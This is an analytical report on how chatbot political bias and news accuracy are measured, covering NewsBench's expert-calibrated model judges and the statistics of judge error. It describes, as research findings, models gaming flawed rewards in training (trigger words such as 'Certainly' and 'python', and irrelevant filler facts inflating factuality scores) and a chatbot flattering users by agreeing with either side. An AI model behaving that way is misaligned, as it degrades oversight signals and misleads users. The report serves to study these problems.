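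Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics even-handedly and then measures whether it does. If the definition of even-handedness leaves out something important, such as which facts a model volunteers when nobody has asked for an argument, the training may neglect it and the test will miss it. Using a rival's model as the grader doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-5 would miss the same thing if it followed the same instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

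### Slant as users perceive it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans judge the slant of the answers. The participants compared answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names, and produced 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral. Instructing models to be neutral reduced the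 perceived slant and made people trust the answers more.

The researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports that this time people saw Grok as the most left-leaning. Grok 4 got 96 percent on Anthropic's test that autumn. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still give left-leaning answers when someone asks what the country should do.

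Hall also reports that models' grades often differ from the public's perceptions. That is a reason to distrust the grades only if perception is the right standard, and people may see an accurate statement as slanted or a false one as neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values. But if a company trained a chatbot to seem neutral on every subject, the chatbot could hedge about settled facts. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and its answer left the question for each individual to decide.

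Even on questions of value, a balanced answer is still political. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate opinions are political positions too. Harrison adds that a cautious answer can favour the status quo. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty may not feel fairly treated by a chatbot that says the question is complicated. Another option is to have experts write the standard, as NewsBench did for AI-written news answers.

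### One answer, three standards

One of the 30 questions was about the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because it gives people no second chance and because abolition shows that "human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning.

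Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored this answer, but their published criteria indicate how they would treat it:

| Standard | What the verdict depends on | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the user asked | Biased if the question was open, acceptable if the user wanted the case for abolition |
| Anthropic | How well the model argues the opposite case on request | Even-handed if both arguments are equally good |
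| Users | Who is reading | Left-leaning on average, more so to Republicans |

The same words could therefore pass two of the tests and fail the third. A company could also choose the standard that suited its model. Before relying on a claim that a chatbot is "unbiased", a government buyer would need to know which standard the company used and decide whether it fits the intended use. Even-handedness matters a good deal for a speechwriting tool, but unprompted opinions are a more likely problem for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about policy.

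### Judges on harder cases

Anthropic's test compares two answers to opposite requests. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for international conflicts. Each pair of prompts describes the same imaginary violation of international law, such as a war crime, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. For example, Russia attacks Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. A fair model should classify, assess and defend the two acts in the same way.

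Claude Opus 4.5 scored how unequally the answers treated the two countries, on five aspects such as loaded language and assignment of blame, for a total of 0 to 15. All seven models tested were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontroversial ones. The researchers checked Claude against a second judge, GLM-4.7, and against two people who rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores:

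| Weighted kappa | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On the randomly chosen half of the 50 pairs, which better represents the whole test, the judges fell 0.12 and 0.15 short of human agreement. Over all 50 pairs, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.42. Much of that larger gap comes from the other half, which Abboud and colleagues had selected for maximal disagreement. If that means disagreement between the judges, at least one judge had to be far from the human ratings on each of those pairs. The judges are therefore reasonably good on typical pairs but much less reliable on the most disputed ones, which people are also most likely to appeal.

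The two judges, Claude and GLM-4.7, ranked the seven models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But GLM-4.7 scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did. Claude's scores on the conflict and tension pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. If a buyer accepted only models that scored below 4, at least one would pass with Claude as the judge, but none would pass with GLM-4.7. Abboud and colleagues sensibly advise using the scores to compare models and conditions, not to judge individual pairs.

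The judges in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) agreed with one another more, but there was a problem with the centre of the scale. The researchers put eight models through role-plays about issues such as unions and free healthcare, and three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the answers. The researchers chose these judges because they seemed to lean in different directions, hoping that no single lean would dominate. They converted the results to a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

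The judges also scored three control texts. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, but the balanced one averaged +15.5. All three judges gave the balanced text nearly the same score, so averaging them didn't remove the leftward offset. Seven of the eight models had average scores between about +25 and +39. If +15.5 is the true neutral point, those seven lean left by only about 9 to 23 points.

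Subtracting 15.5 from every score may not be the right correction, though. If the left and right control texts were equally partisan, the centre would be halfway between their scores, at about −6. The "balanced" text may also have leaned slightly left, since someone had to judge that it was balanced. The scoring scheme itself may also push scores to the left. Judges rate ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and nuanced pragmatism appears to be one of the liberal ones, so a text that carefully weighs both sides would earn points towards the left.

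Judges may also find it harder to place some newer models' answers politically. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, political questions worded to favour opposite sides. Some versions differed only in terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of cases for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. A model's slant score therefore depends partly on how testers phrase the questions.

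Three model judges scored the written answers. On the open-weight models' answers, their combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.85, and any two judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral 70 to 78 percent of the time. On the closed models' answers, that agreement fell to 40 to 58 percent, perhaps because those answers were more hedged and so more of them fell near the boundaries between categories. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the judges with people only on the open-weight models' answers, so the 0.85 correlation may not hold for the closed models.

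The choice of judge also mattered more for some measures than for others. Using a single judge changed the estimated average effect of wording by only 0.09 points on a five-point scale. But depending on the judge, 7.8 to 20.5 percent of the open-weight models' written answers switched sides when the terms changed.

Measures of change can also be less reliable than measures of position. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used three judges, with criteria partly inspired by OpenAI's, to measure how far models move towards a user's politics. The judges' rankings of the models' initial positions correlated at 0.91 or higher. The correlations were only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts after a user revealed both an identity and an opinion. Fu and colleagues reason that a judge's political bias should largely cancel out when they subtract one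 score from another. That works if the bias is the same in both scores, but random errors don't cancel, and they matter more when the shift is small.

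## NewsBench: model judges calibrated on an expert panel

In May 2026, Forum AI published NewsBench, a test of how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Campbell Brown, a veteran news anchor and former head of news at Meta, co-founded the company. Andrew Hall, who objects to AI companies grading their own chatbots for bias, advises Forum AI and is one of NewsBench's five authors. OpenAI and Anthropic had written their own definitions of political bias, whereas Forum AI asked journalists, former officials and policy specialists to write the standards, and then tuned language models to apply them.

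### How Forum AI built the standards and the judges

*NewsBench* used two groups of experts. Senior experts, including journalists, intelligence professionals and government leaders, explained in long interviews how they judge political information. Forum AI turned these interviews into written standards. The second group, made up of specialists, applied the standards to real chatbot answers, and Forum AI revised the wording until agreement stopped improving. For example, agreement on the type of source a chatbot had cited rose from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.82.

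The specialists also produced the reference ratings. At least two of them labelled each test item independently, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. Forum AI then compared its model judges' ratings with these labels, found where the two differed most, and had an AI coding agent suggest changes to the judges' instructions. It repeated this until the scores levelled off, then tested the finished judges on held-out items.

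In Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Hall describes the aim as capturing the "central tendency of expert judgment". A judge built this way gives one verdict even when the experts still disagree.

### Expert agreement and judge scores

The table shows how closely the experts agreed on the test sets and how well the judges matched the final labels. The judges' scores are macro F1, as in the test of 15 models against PolitiFact.

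| What the raters decided | Possible answers | Test items (approx.) | Expert agreement (alpha) | Judge (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 6 | 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet or not | 2 | 150 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Claim true or false | 2 | 300 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Answer neutral or not | 2 | 160 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Direction of lean | 3 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The two columns are on different scales, so the judge's 0.30 lead on factual claims does not show that it beats the experts. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, but macro F1 does not. If 80 of 100 claims are true, a judge that calls every claim true without checking any has an F1 of 0.89 on true claims and 0 on false ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.44.

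The columns also measure different things. Alpha measures agreement between individual experts, while the judge's score measures agreement with labels that a senior expert has cleaned up. This helps explain how a judge can score 0.95 on state-controlled outlets when the experts' alpha was only 0.69.

A rough conversion is possible for factual claims. The published precision and recall figures fit a breakdown close to this one:

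| Per 100 test claims | Judge: true | Judge: false |
|---|---|---|
| Final label: true | 55 | 20 |
| Final label: false | 6 | 19 |

The judge matches the final labels on 74 claims. Chance alone would produce about 55 or 56 matches, so kappa is about 0.42, close to the experts' alpha of 0.39. On facts, the judge seems to agree with the final labels about as well as the experts agree with one another. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because the final labels should be less noisy than one expert's.

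Forum AI's launch announcement, *Introducing NewsBench*, says the judges reached "86% agreement" with the expert consensus. That figure fits the paper's results for the neutrality judge but not for the claim judge.

### Why experts agreed less on facts than on neutrality

The experts agreed less about facts (alpha of 0.39) than about neutrality (0.72). One would expect the opposite, since people can look up a fact but have no agreed zero point for slant. *NewsBench* attributes most of the factual disagreement to how strictly experts applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they add up to "most states".

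This difference in cut-offs is a believable explanation, but there are probably others. The neutrality raters followed a flowchart showing what to look for. The fact-checkers had to find their own evidence, so one may have found a document that the other missed. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) gave three raters the same search results for each claim, and all three agreed on 82 percent of 50 claims (kappa 0.73).

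The small number of false claims also lowers alpha. If about a quarter of the test claims were false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts agreed on roughly 77 percent of all the test claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report that two people who labelled 300 claims agreed on almost the same share, 78 percent, but with a kappa of 0.50. Their sample contained equal numbers of claims that an automatic checker had accepted and rejected, so the two people were less likely to agree by chance.

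A flowchart can produce high agreement among raters on any definition, including a poor one. If it told them to fail every answer longer than 200 words, they would agree almost perfectly. High agreement on neutrality therefore doesn't show that neutrality is more objective than truth.

### Splitting answers into claims

Before the judge can check an answer, another model has to divide it into claims. NewsBench's method builds on three earlier ones. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. It gives every fact equal weight and, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. SAFE checks each fact with web searches instead. Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice,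 opinions and fiction.

How an answer is split into claims can affect the result. SAFE turned a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A model could raise its score with trivial facts of this kind. NewsBench tries to prevent this by keeping only specific claims that stand on their own and make a single assertion. But model-written lists of claims can vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

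### Ambiguous claims count as true

NewsBench's experts called a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. They counted a claim as true if it was ambiguous or if people could legitimately disagree about it. VeriScore, by contrast, counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence is inconclusive.

Whether unsettled claims count as errors can matter more than which model is being tested. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model answers against search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent and left the other 42 percent unsettled. VeriScore's rule would count 45 percent of the claims against the models, while NewsBench's would count about 3 percent. The raters had at most ten search results per claim, so more research would have settled some of the unsettled claims.

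NewsBench's rule is fair to a chatbot that reports something true but obscure. It can also accept fabricated claims. If a chatbot made up a quotation from an unnamed official, there might be no evidence against it, so the claim would count as true, whereas a newspaper editor would want the reporter to produce the source.

### Which broadcasters count as state-controlled

The standard for sources flags outlets whose editorial independence is "compromised by state control". *NewsBench* gives RT, CGTN, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as examples. It exempts the BBC, NPR, PBS and Deutsche Welle as state-funded but editorially independent.

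Few people would dispute flagging Xinhua, China's official news agency. Al Jazeera, which is funded by Qatar, is a harder case. Someone might trust its reporting from Gaza but not its reporting on the Qatari government, yet the flag is either on or off for the whole outlet. Experts who had helped to calibrate the standards agreed on the flag at an alpha of 0.93, while those who labelled the test set, and had not helped, reached only 0.69. With so few items the drop may be partly chance, but it may also be less obvious when the flag applies to people who weren't involved when Forum AI set the standards.

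The flag produces one of the most widely reported results. On foreign policy questions, 35 percent of answers cited at least one state-controlled outlet, with ChatGPT at 51 percent and Grok at 44 percent. Some of the citations are hard to defend, such as Claude citing Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. But Forum AI doesn't report how many of the flagged citations were to Al Jazeera. If many were, the 35 percent partly measures how often chatbots use a major Middle Eastern broadcaster during a war with Iran. Publishing the figure with and without Al Jazeera would show how much it affects the result.

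The flag and the type of source also determine a quality score from 0 to 100. The score does not yet penalise fabricated sources, so an invented journal article might score as high as a real one. It also doesn't measure whether the chatbot reported its source correctly. Claude had the highest source score of the four chatbots, 81.5, yet 41 percent of its answers contained at least one claim that the judge rated false.

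### The claims that the judge rejected and the experts accepted

The judge is more reliable when it accepts claims than when it rejects them. In the breakdown above, about half of the claims it called false were true according to the experts. Amatya and colleagues found the same tendency in VeriScore. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

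Forum AI had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 of these disputed claims. They found that 60 percent were either correctly flagged or meaningfully ambiguous. In one case, a chatbot had said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Including the flags the experts had agreed with from the start, *NewsBench* concludes that roughly 85 percent of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

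The review is useful because it shows that some of the expert labels were probably wrong, and a judge shouldn't lose marks for correcting an expert's mistake. But the 60 percent combines these probable mistakes with ambiguous claims. NewsBench's own rule counts an ambiguous claim as true, so flagging one is an error, even if it seems defensible. If most of the 60 percent were ambiguous, the judge was applying a stricter standard than the one the experts had written.

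The review also covered disagreements in only one direction. It could find claims that the experts had wrongly accepted, but not false claims that both the experts and the judge had missed.

### How small errors add up over an answer

NewsBench fails an answer on accuracy if the judge calls any of its claims false, so longer answers give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of true claims and its mistakes are independent. An answer with 17 claims, all true, passes only if the judge flags none of them. The probability of that is 0.98^17, or about 0.71, so about 29 percent of error-free answers of this length would fail.

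The last column of this table applies the same 2 percent to the average length of each model's answers. The other columns are NewsBench's results for the versions available on 10 May 2026, all of which could search the web.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims flagged as false | Answers with a flagged claim | Error-free answers that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 24% |
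| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 29% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 32% |

Answer length changes the order at the bottom of the ranking. The judge flagged a smaller share of Grok's claims than of Claude's, but Grok made more claims per answer, so slightly more of its answers failed. The share of claims flagged is the better measure of how often a sentence from a chatbot is wrong, and it is below 5 percent for all four models.

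The 2 percent is only an illustration, and it is too high for GPT-5.5. The judge flagged just 0.85 percent of that model's claims in total, so it can't have wrongly flagged 2 percent of the true ones. For Claude, 2 percent would mean that nearly half of the flags were mistakes, which is about the rate on the test set. The independence assumption also exaggerates the effect somewhat. If flags were independent, 53 percent of Claude's answers would fail at its flag rate of 4.30 percent, but 41 percent actually did, probably because errors cluster in some answers.

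An equal rate of judge error on both models' claims would not explain the whole gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude. Even if every flag on GPT-5.5 was a mistake and the judge wrongly flagged Claude's claims equally often, only about 14 percent of error-free Claude answers would fail, far below the observed 41 percent. Either Claude made more factual errors, or the judge wrongly flagged its claims more often.

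The test-set error rate can't be used to correct these results. The judge rejected about 27 percent of the true claims in the test set, but it flagged less than 5 percent of all claims in the final results. Either the test claims were much harder than usual, or the judge worked differently in the final run.

Errors also add up across the three kinds of test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error. At least 54 percent must therefore have failed on bias or sources alone, so reading the 90 percent figure as the share of false answers would be badly misleading.

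### Neutrality and the unpublished flowcharts

| Model | Answers that passed as neutral | Direction of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each 1 right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each 1 right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each 1 right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each 1 left |

The ratios leave out answers that passed and failures with no clear direction. A few verdicts can also change them a lot. Of 100 Claude failures with a direction, about 93 leaned left and 7 leaned right. If the judge had labeled three of the 93 as leaning right, the ratio would have fallen from almost 13 to 9. A judge with a macro F1 of 0.73 on direction could easily make three such mistakes, so the direction of each model's lean is much more certain than its size.

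The neutrality flowchart sorts prompts into types, such as factual, loaded or normative, and applies a different standard to each. Forum AI gives two example prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini passed. ChatGPT failed both because it agreed with whichever view the prompt expressed, and Grok failed both because it took the right-wing position each time.

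The verdict on ChatGPT depends on what the user was asking for. If the prompts asked it to argue a case, agreeing with each would be what the user wanted, and Anthropic's paired test might well count the two answers as even-handed. But agreeing with both is flattery if the prompts were opinions for the chatbot to assess. The flowchart determines which reading applies, but Forum AI keeps it secret as proprietary. *NewsBench* describes the main principles and concedes that people can reasonably disagree with them, but outsiders can't apply the rules themselves to check whether they reach the same verdicts.

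### Judges from the tested companies

Forum AI's judges run on models from the same AI companies that Brown says are "essentially grading their own homework". GPT-5.2 rated the sources, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 checked the claims, Claude Opus 4.6 judged neutrality, and GPT-5.4 judged the direction of lean.

This matters most for accuracy, where GPT-5.5 helped check its own answers and came out far ahead. The judge could search the web, which should catch many errors. But if GPT-5.5 misread a government report when it wrote an answer, it might misread the report the same way when it checked the answer and miss the error, which would be less likely if Claude had made the mistake.

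The other results give no sign of general favouritism. GPT-5.2 ranked ChatGPT third of four on sources, and GPT-5.4 found ChatGPT's failures the most lopsided. But a judge could still make the same mistakes as the model it rates without favouring it. Forum AI reports how well each judge matched the experts overall, but not separately for each tested model. Experts could test whether GPT-5.5's lead is real by checking a few hundred claims from each of the four models without knowing which model wrote them.

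### Forum AI's commercial interest

Forum AI also sells the kind of services that NewsBench is meant to show a need for. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and supplies data for training them. Forum AI's *Expert-in-the-Loop* ends by inviting AI developers who need such data to get in touch, and HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a conference profile, lists AI labs and government contractors among those Forum AI helps. The company's investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four chatbots in the test. Some of Forum AI's experts are paid, and others own shares in it.

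A company in this position benefits if chatbots appear to do badly and its own judges appear to do well. That doesn't show the results are wrong, and the developers have the opposite interest. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall argues that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government. Forum AI is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it would lose some independence from any developer that became a large customer.

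Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the underlying data, according to The Star. The data might be enough to check factual errors. In one answer, for example, Claude attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who was already dead, and anyone can check that NPR had named Adelita Grijalva as the speaker. To contest a neutrality verdict, Anthropic would also need the flowchart.

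## Using model judges in AI oversight when experts disagree

NewsBench's judges learned their standards from experts who often disagreed, especially about facts. AI developers inherit that disagreement when they add such judges to an oversight pipeline (the tests, filters and training signals they use to check a system's behaviour). How much harm the disagreement does depends on what developers do with the judges' scores.

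### What each use can tolerate

Before releasing a model, a developer can have a judge score its answers and compare its scores with those of other models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for political bias. After release, a judge can filter out answers that look false. In training, the judge's scores can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Outside auditors use judges too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's published grading instructions to test whether models' political neutrality changes with the language of the request.

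A judge's errors are random if they are equally likely for every answer of the same true quality, and systematic if their likelihood also depends on something else about the answer, such as its formatting or language.

| Use | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Averages out over many answers | Can reverse the ranking |
| Auditing how common a fault is | Distorts the estimate, but an auditor can correct it | Distorts the estimate and is hard to correct |
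| Filtering answers | Blocks some good answers and passes some bad ones | Does the same, but mostly to certain topics or styles |
| Training | Mostly slows learning | Can teach the model to exploit the error |

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share *a* of fair answers as slanted and misses a share *b* of slanted ones. Then:

share flagged = a + (1 − a − b) × share that is really slanted

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives an equivalent formula for training. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A model that slants 10 percent of its answers then gets 18 percent flagged, and one that slants 20 percent gets 26 percent flagged. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still gets fewer flags, and with enough questions the developer will identify it.

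An auditor who wants to know how often a model is slanted is worse off, because the judge's figure of 18 percent stays too high however many questions the auditor asks. If only 1 percent of answers were slanted, the judge would still flag 10.8 percent. People can check a sample to estimate the judge's error rates, and the auditor can then calculate the true share, which here is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the audited model's answers as on the sample.

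Now suppose the judge is biased against the better model's style and wrongly flags 25 percent of its fair answers. The judge then flags 31.5 percent of that model's answers in total, so the better model looks worse. Testing more questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

Model judges can favor an answer because of its formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one by 76 percentage points, while the difference for GPT-4o was only 10 points. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 percent for the four models that strongly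 preferred it. The questions weren't about news, but the same preference could raise the ratings of a news chatbot that uses bullet points.

The cross-language audit has a similar weakness. Its judge is given instructions in English whatever language the answer is in. If the judge grades answers in some languages more harshly, that could look like a change in the audited model's political slant.

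The noisier the judge, the larger a difference between models has to be before it can be trusted. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether models abandoned a position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. Two people who labelled 30 of the same items agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, and the judge agreed with them at 0.405 to 0.469. With so few items, the true agreement between the two people could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Ministral 8B abandoned its position on 87 percent of the questions and Nemotron 3 Super on 23 percent, and random errors are very unlikely to explain a gap that size. But Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small differed by only five questions out of 90, so a few wrong verdicts could reverse their order.

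### Training against a judge

A model in training changes in response to its score, unlike a model under test. If a certain kind of bad answer earns a reward, the model will produce more of it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they had added errors. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. The results were different when the checker rewarded any answer that contained a particular word:

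- When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but they stopped improving early.
- When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. Their accuracy fell almost to zero.

Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a judge that scores well on a fixed test may still be unsafe to train against. In another version, the checker accepted nearly right answers. By about the 50th training step it was rewarding almost everything, and progress stalled. A factuality judge that accepts half-truths might have the same effect.

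Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that, overall, the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They add that random errors can still do harm, because they can lower final accuracy when training time is limited, and some models tolerate far fewer of them than others.

Doing sums is very different from judging news, but rewards for factuality have gone wrong in a similar way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that models could raise their scores by adding general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. Models trained with two versions of the reward that ignored relevance won only 43.5 and 36.9 percent of comparisons with the original model. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4 percent, and the share of correct facts still rose by 23 points.

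Including relevance in the reward doesn't always prevent filler. When Amatya and colleagues re-tested several training methods in October 2026, one such reward still rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, because its factuality part outweighed its relevance part. Other rewards were higher for short answers or a particular format.

Rewards for neutrality must also discourage answers that say little. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge that places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Answers at the midpoint receive the highest reward, but unhelpful answers receive none, even if they are balanced.

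The position of the midpoint then matters a lot. Khetan and Khetan's three judges scored a balanced text 15.5 points left of zero. This offset doesn't affect comparisons between models if it shifts every score equally. But a model trained to score zero with those judges could end up about 15 points to the right of the balanced text.

### How closely a judge can match noisy experts

Developers usually check a judge against experts before relying on it, but noise in the experts' ratings limits how closely even a perfect judge can match them.

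Assume that each expert's rating is the sum of two parts: the item's score on a standard that all the experts share, and a random error. The errors are equally large on average, and unrelated to the standard, to one another and to the judge's scores. If two experts' ratings correlate at r, then:

highest correlation with one expert = √r

highest correlation with the average of k experts = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

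If two experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.5, the part they share accounts for half of the variance in each expert's ratings, because only that part can make them correlate. A perfect judge, whose ratings match the shared part exactly, would correlate with one expert at √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging three experts' ratings leaves the variance of the shared part at 0.5 and cuts the variance of the errors from 0.5 to about 0.17. The shared part is then 75 percent of the total variance, so the perfect judge would correlate with the average at √0.75, or about 0.87.

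| Reference rating (r = 0.5) | Perfect judge | One more expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Average of three experts | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Average of ten experts | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The last column is the fair baseline for a judge. If three experts correlate with one another at 0.50, a fourth expert would correlate with their average at 0.61, so a judge that scores 0.61 is no better than another expert, even though its score is higher than 0.50. On the facts in NewsBench, the experts' alpha was 0.39. If we treat alpha as a correlation, even a perfect judge could correlate with any one of those experts at only about 0.62.

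These limits don't hold when experts have different standards. Suppose one expert counts one-sided story selection as slant and another counts only loaded language. Each applies their own rule without error, and their ratings correlate at 0.5. A judge that copies the first expert correlates at 1.00 with that expert and 0.50 with the other, and a judge that reproduces their average correlates at 0.87 with both. All of these judge correlations except the 0.50 exceed the supposed limit of 0.71. A perfect judge is also impossible here, because the experts have no shared standard for it to match.

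The limits also don't hold if experts share mistakes, for instance by all relying on an outlet's reputation. Part of r then reflects the shared mistake, so a judge that makes the same mistake can reach the limit while an accurate judge will fall short of it. A judge that exceeds the limit may have seen the experts' ratings in training.

Lail (2026) points out in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that ordinary rating data, in which each expert rates each item once, can't separate an expert's own inconsistency from real differences between experts. A developer can address this by having the experts rate some items twice, a few weeks apart. If an expert's two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.5, noise could explain all the disagreement between experts. If they correlate at 0.95, most of the disagreement comes from different standards.

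### When a judge seems to beat people

Some studies report that model judges match the human consensus better than people match one another, particularly on disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method of comparison alone can produce this result.

They re-analysed three collections of human ratings: 1,163 summaries of computer code with three raters each, 400 notes by programmers on changes to code with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability. The original studies had compared the judge with a pooled label, such as the median rating. That comparison favours the judge, as in the table above.

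He and colleagues made two changes. They set each rater aside in turn and compared that person with the pooled label of the others, and they did this separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. For example, the raters disagreed strongly about how well 200 of the notes explained the reason for a change:

| Comparison on the 200 disputed notes | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Among the six raters | 0.40 |
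| GPT-4 and the pooled label | 0.63 |
| One rater and the pooled label of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4 leads by 0.23 on the usual comparison but by only 0.06 on the fair one, and that could be chance.

On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo kept its lead after this correction, but the researchers had chosen these items because the human raters disagreed about them, without considering the judge's scores. That choice guarantees low agreement among the raters. It also favors the judge, because even a judge no more accurate than the raters will often score somewhere between them and so seem to match their average unusually well.

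To test this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were disputed. The human rater's lead was 0.39 to 0.48, larger than GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries (0.26 to 0.30). So a lead on disputed items doesn't show that a judge is better than people.

Over all items, the best judge from each original study did slightly or substantially worse than a fellow rater on every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The judges also did worse than a fellow rater on items where people were unanimous. Selecting those items exaggerates the gap too, since unanimous raters agree perfectly by definition, but on the programmers' notes GPT-4 still did worse than a rater whose ratings weren't used to select the items.

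All of these data come from software tasks, so the size of the gaps and the ranking of judges may differ for news. The statistical problems would arise with any noisy ratings, including ratings of news. They can also make a judge look worse than it is, as the choice of disputed pairs may have done in the test of models' even-handedness about international conflicts.

Raters of political slant in news may also divide along political lines, a difficulty mostly absent when rating code. A conservative rater held out and compared with a mostly liberal panel would look like a poor rater, so the baseline would depend on who was on the panel.

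He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. An item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight. This weighting makes sense for ranking judges, but a slant judge could score well while rating the most contested stories badly.

### Forcing one answer

Rating forms that allow only one answer can exaggerate disagreement between experts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that these forms can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model judge.

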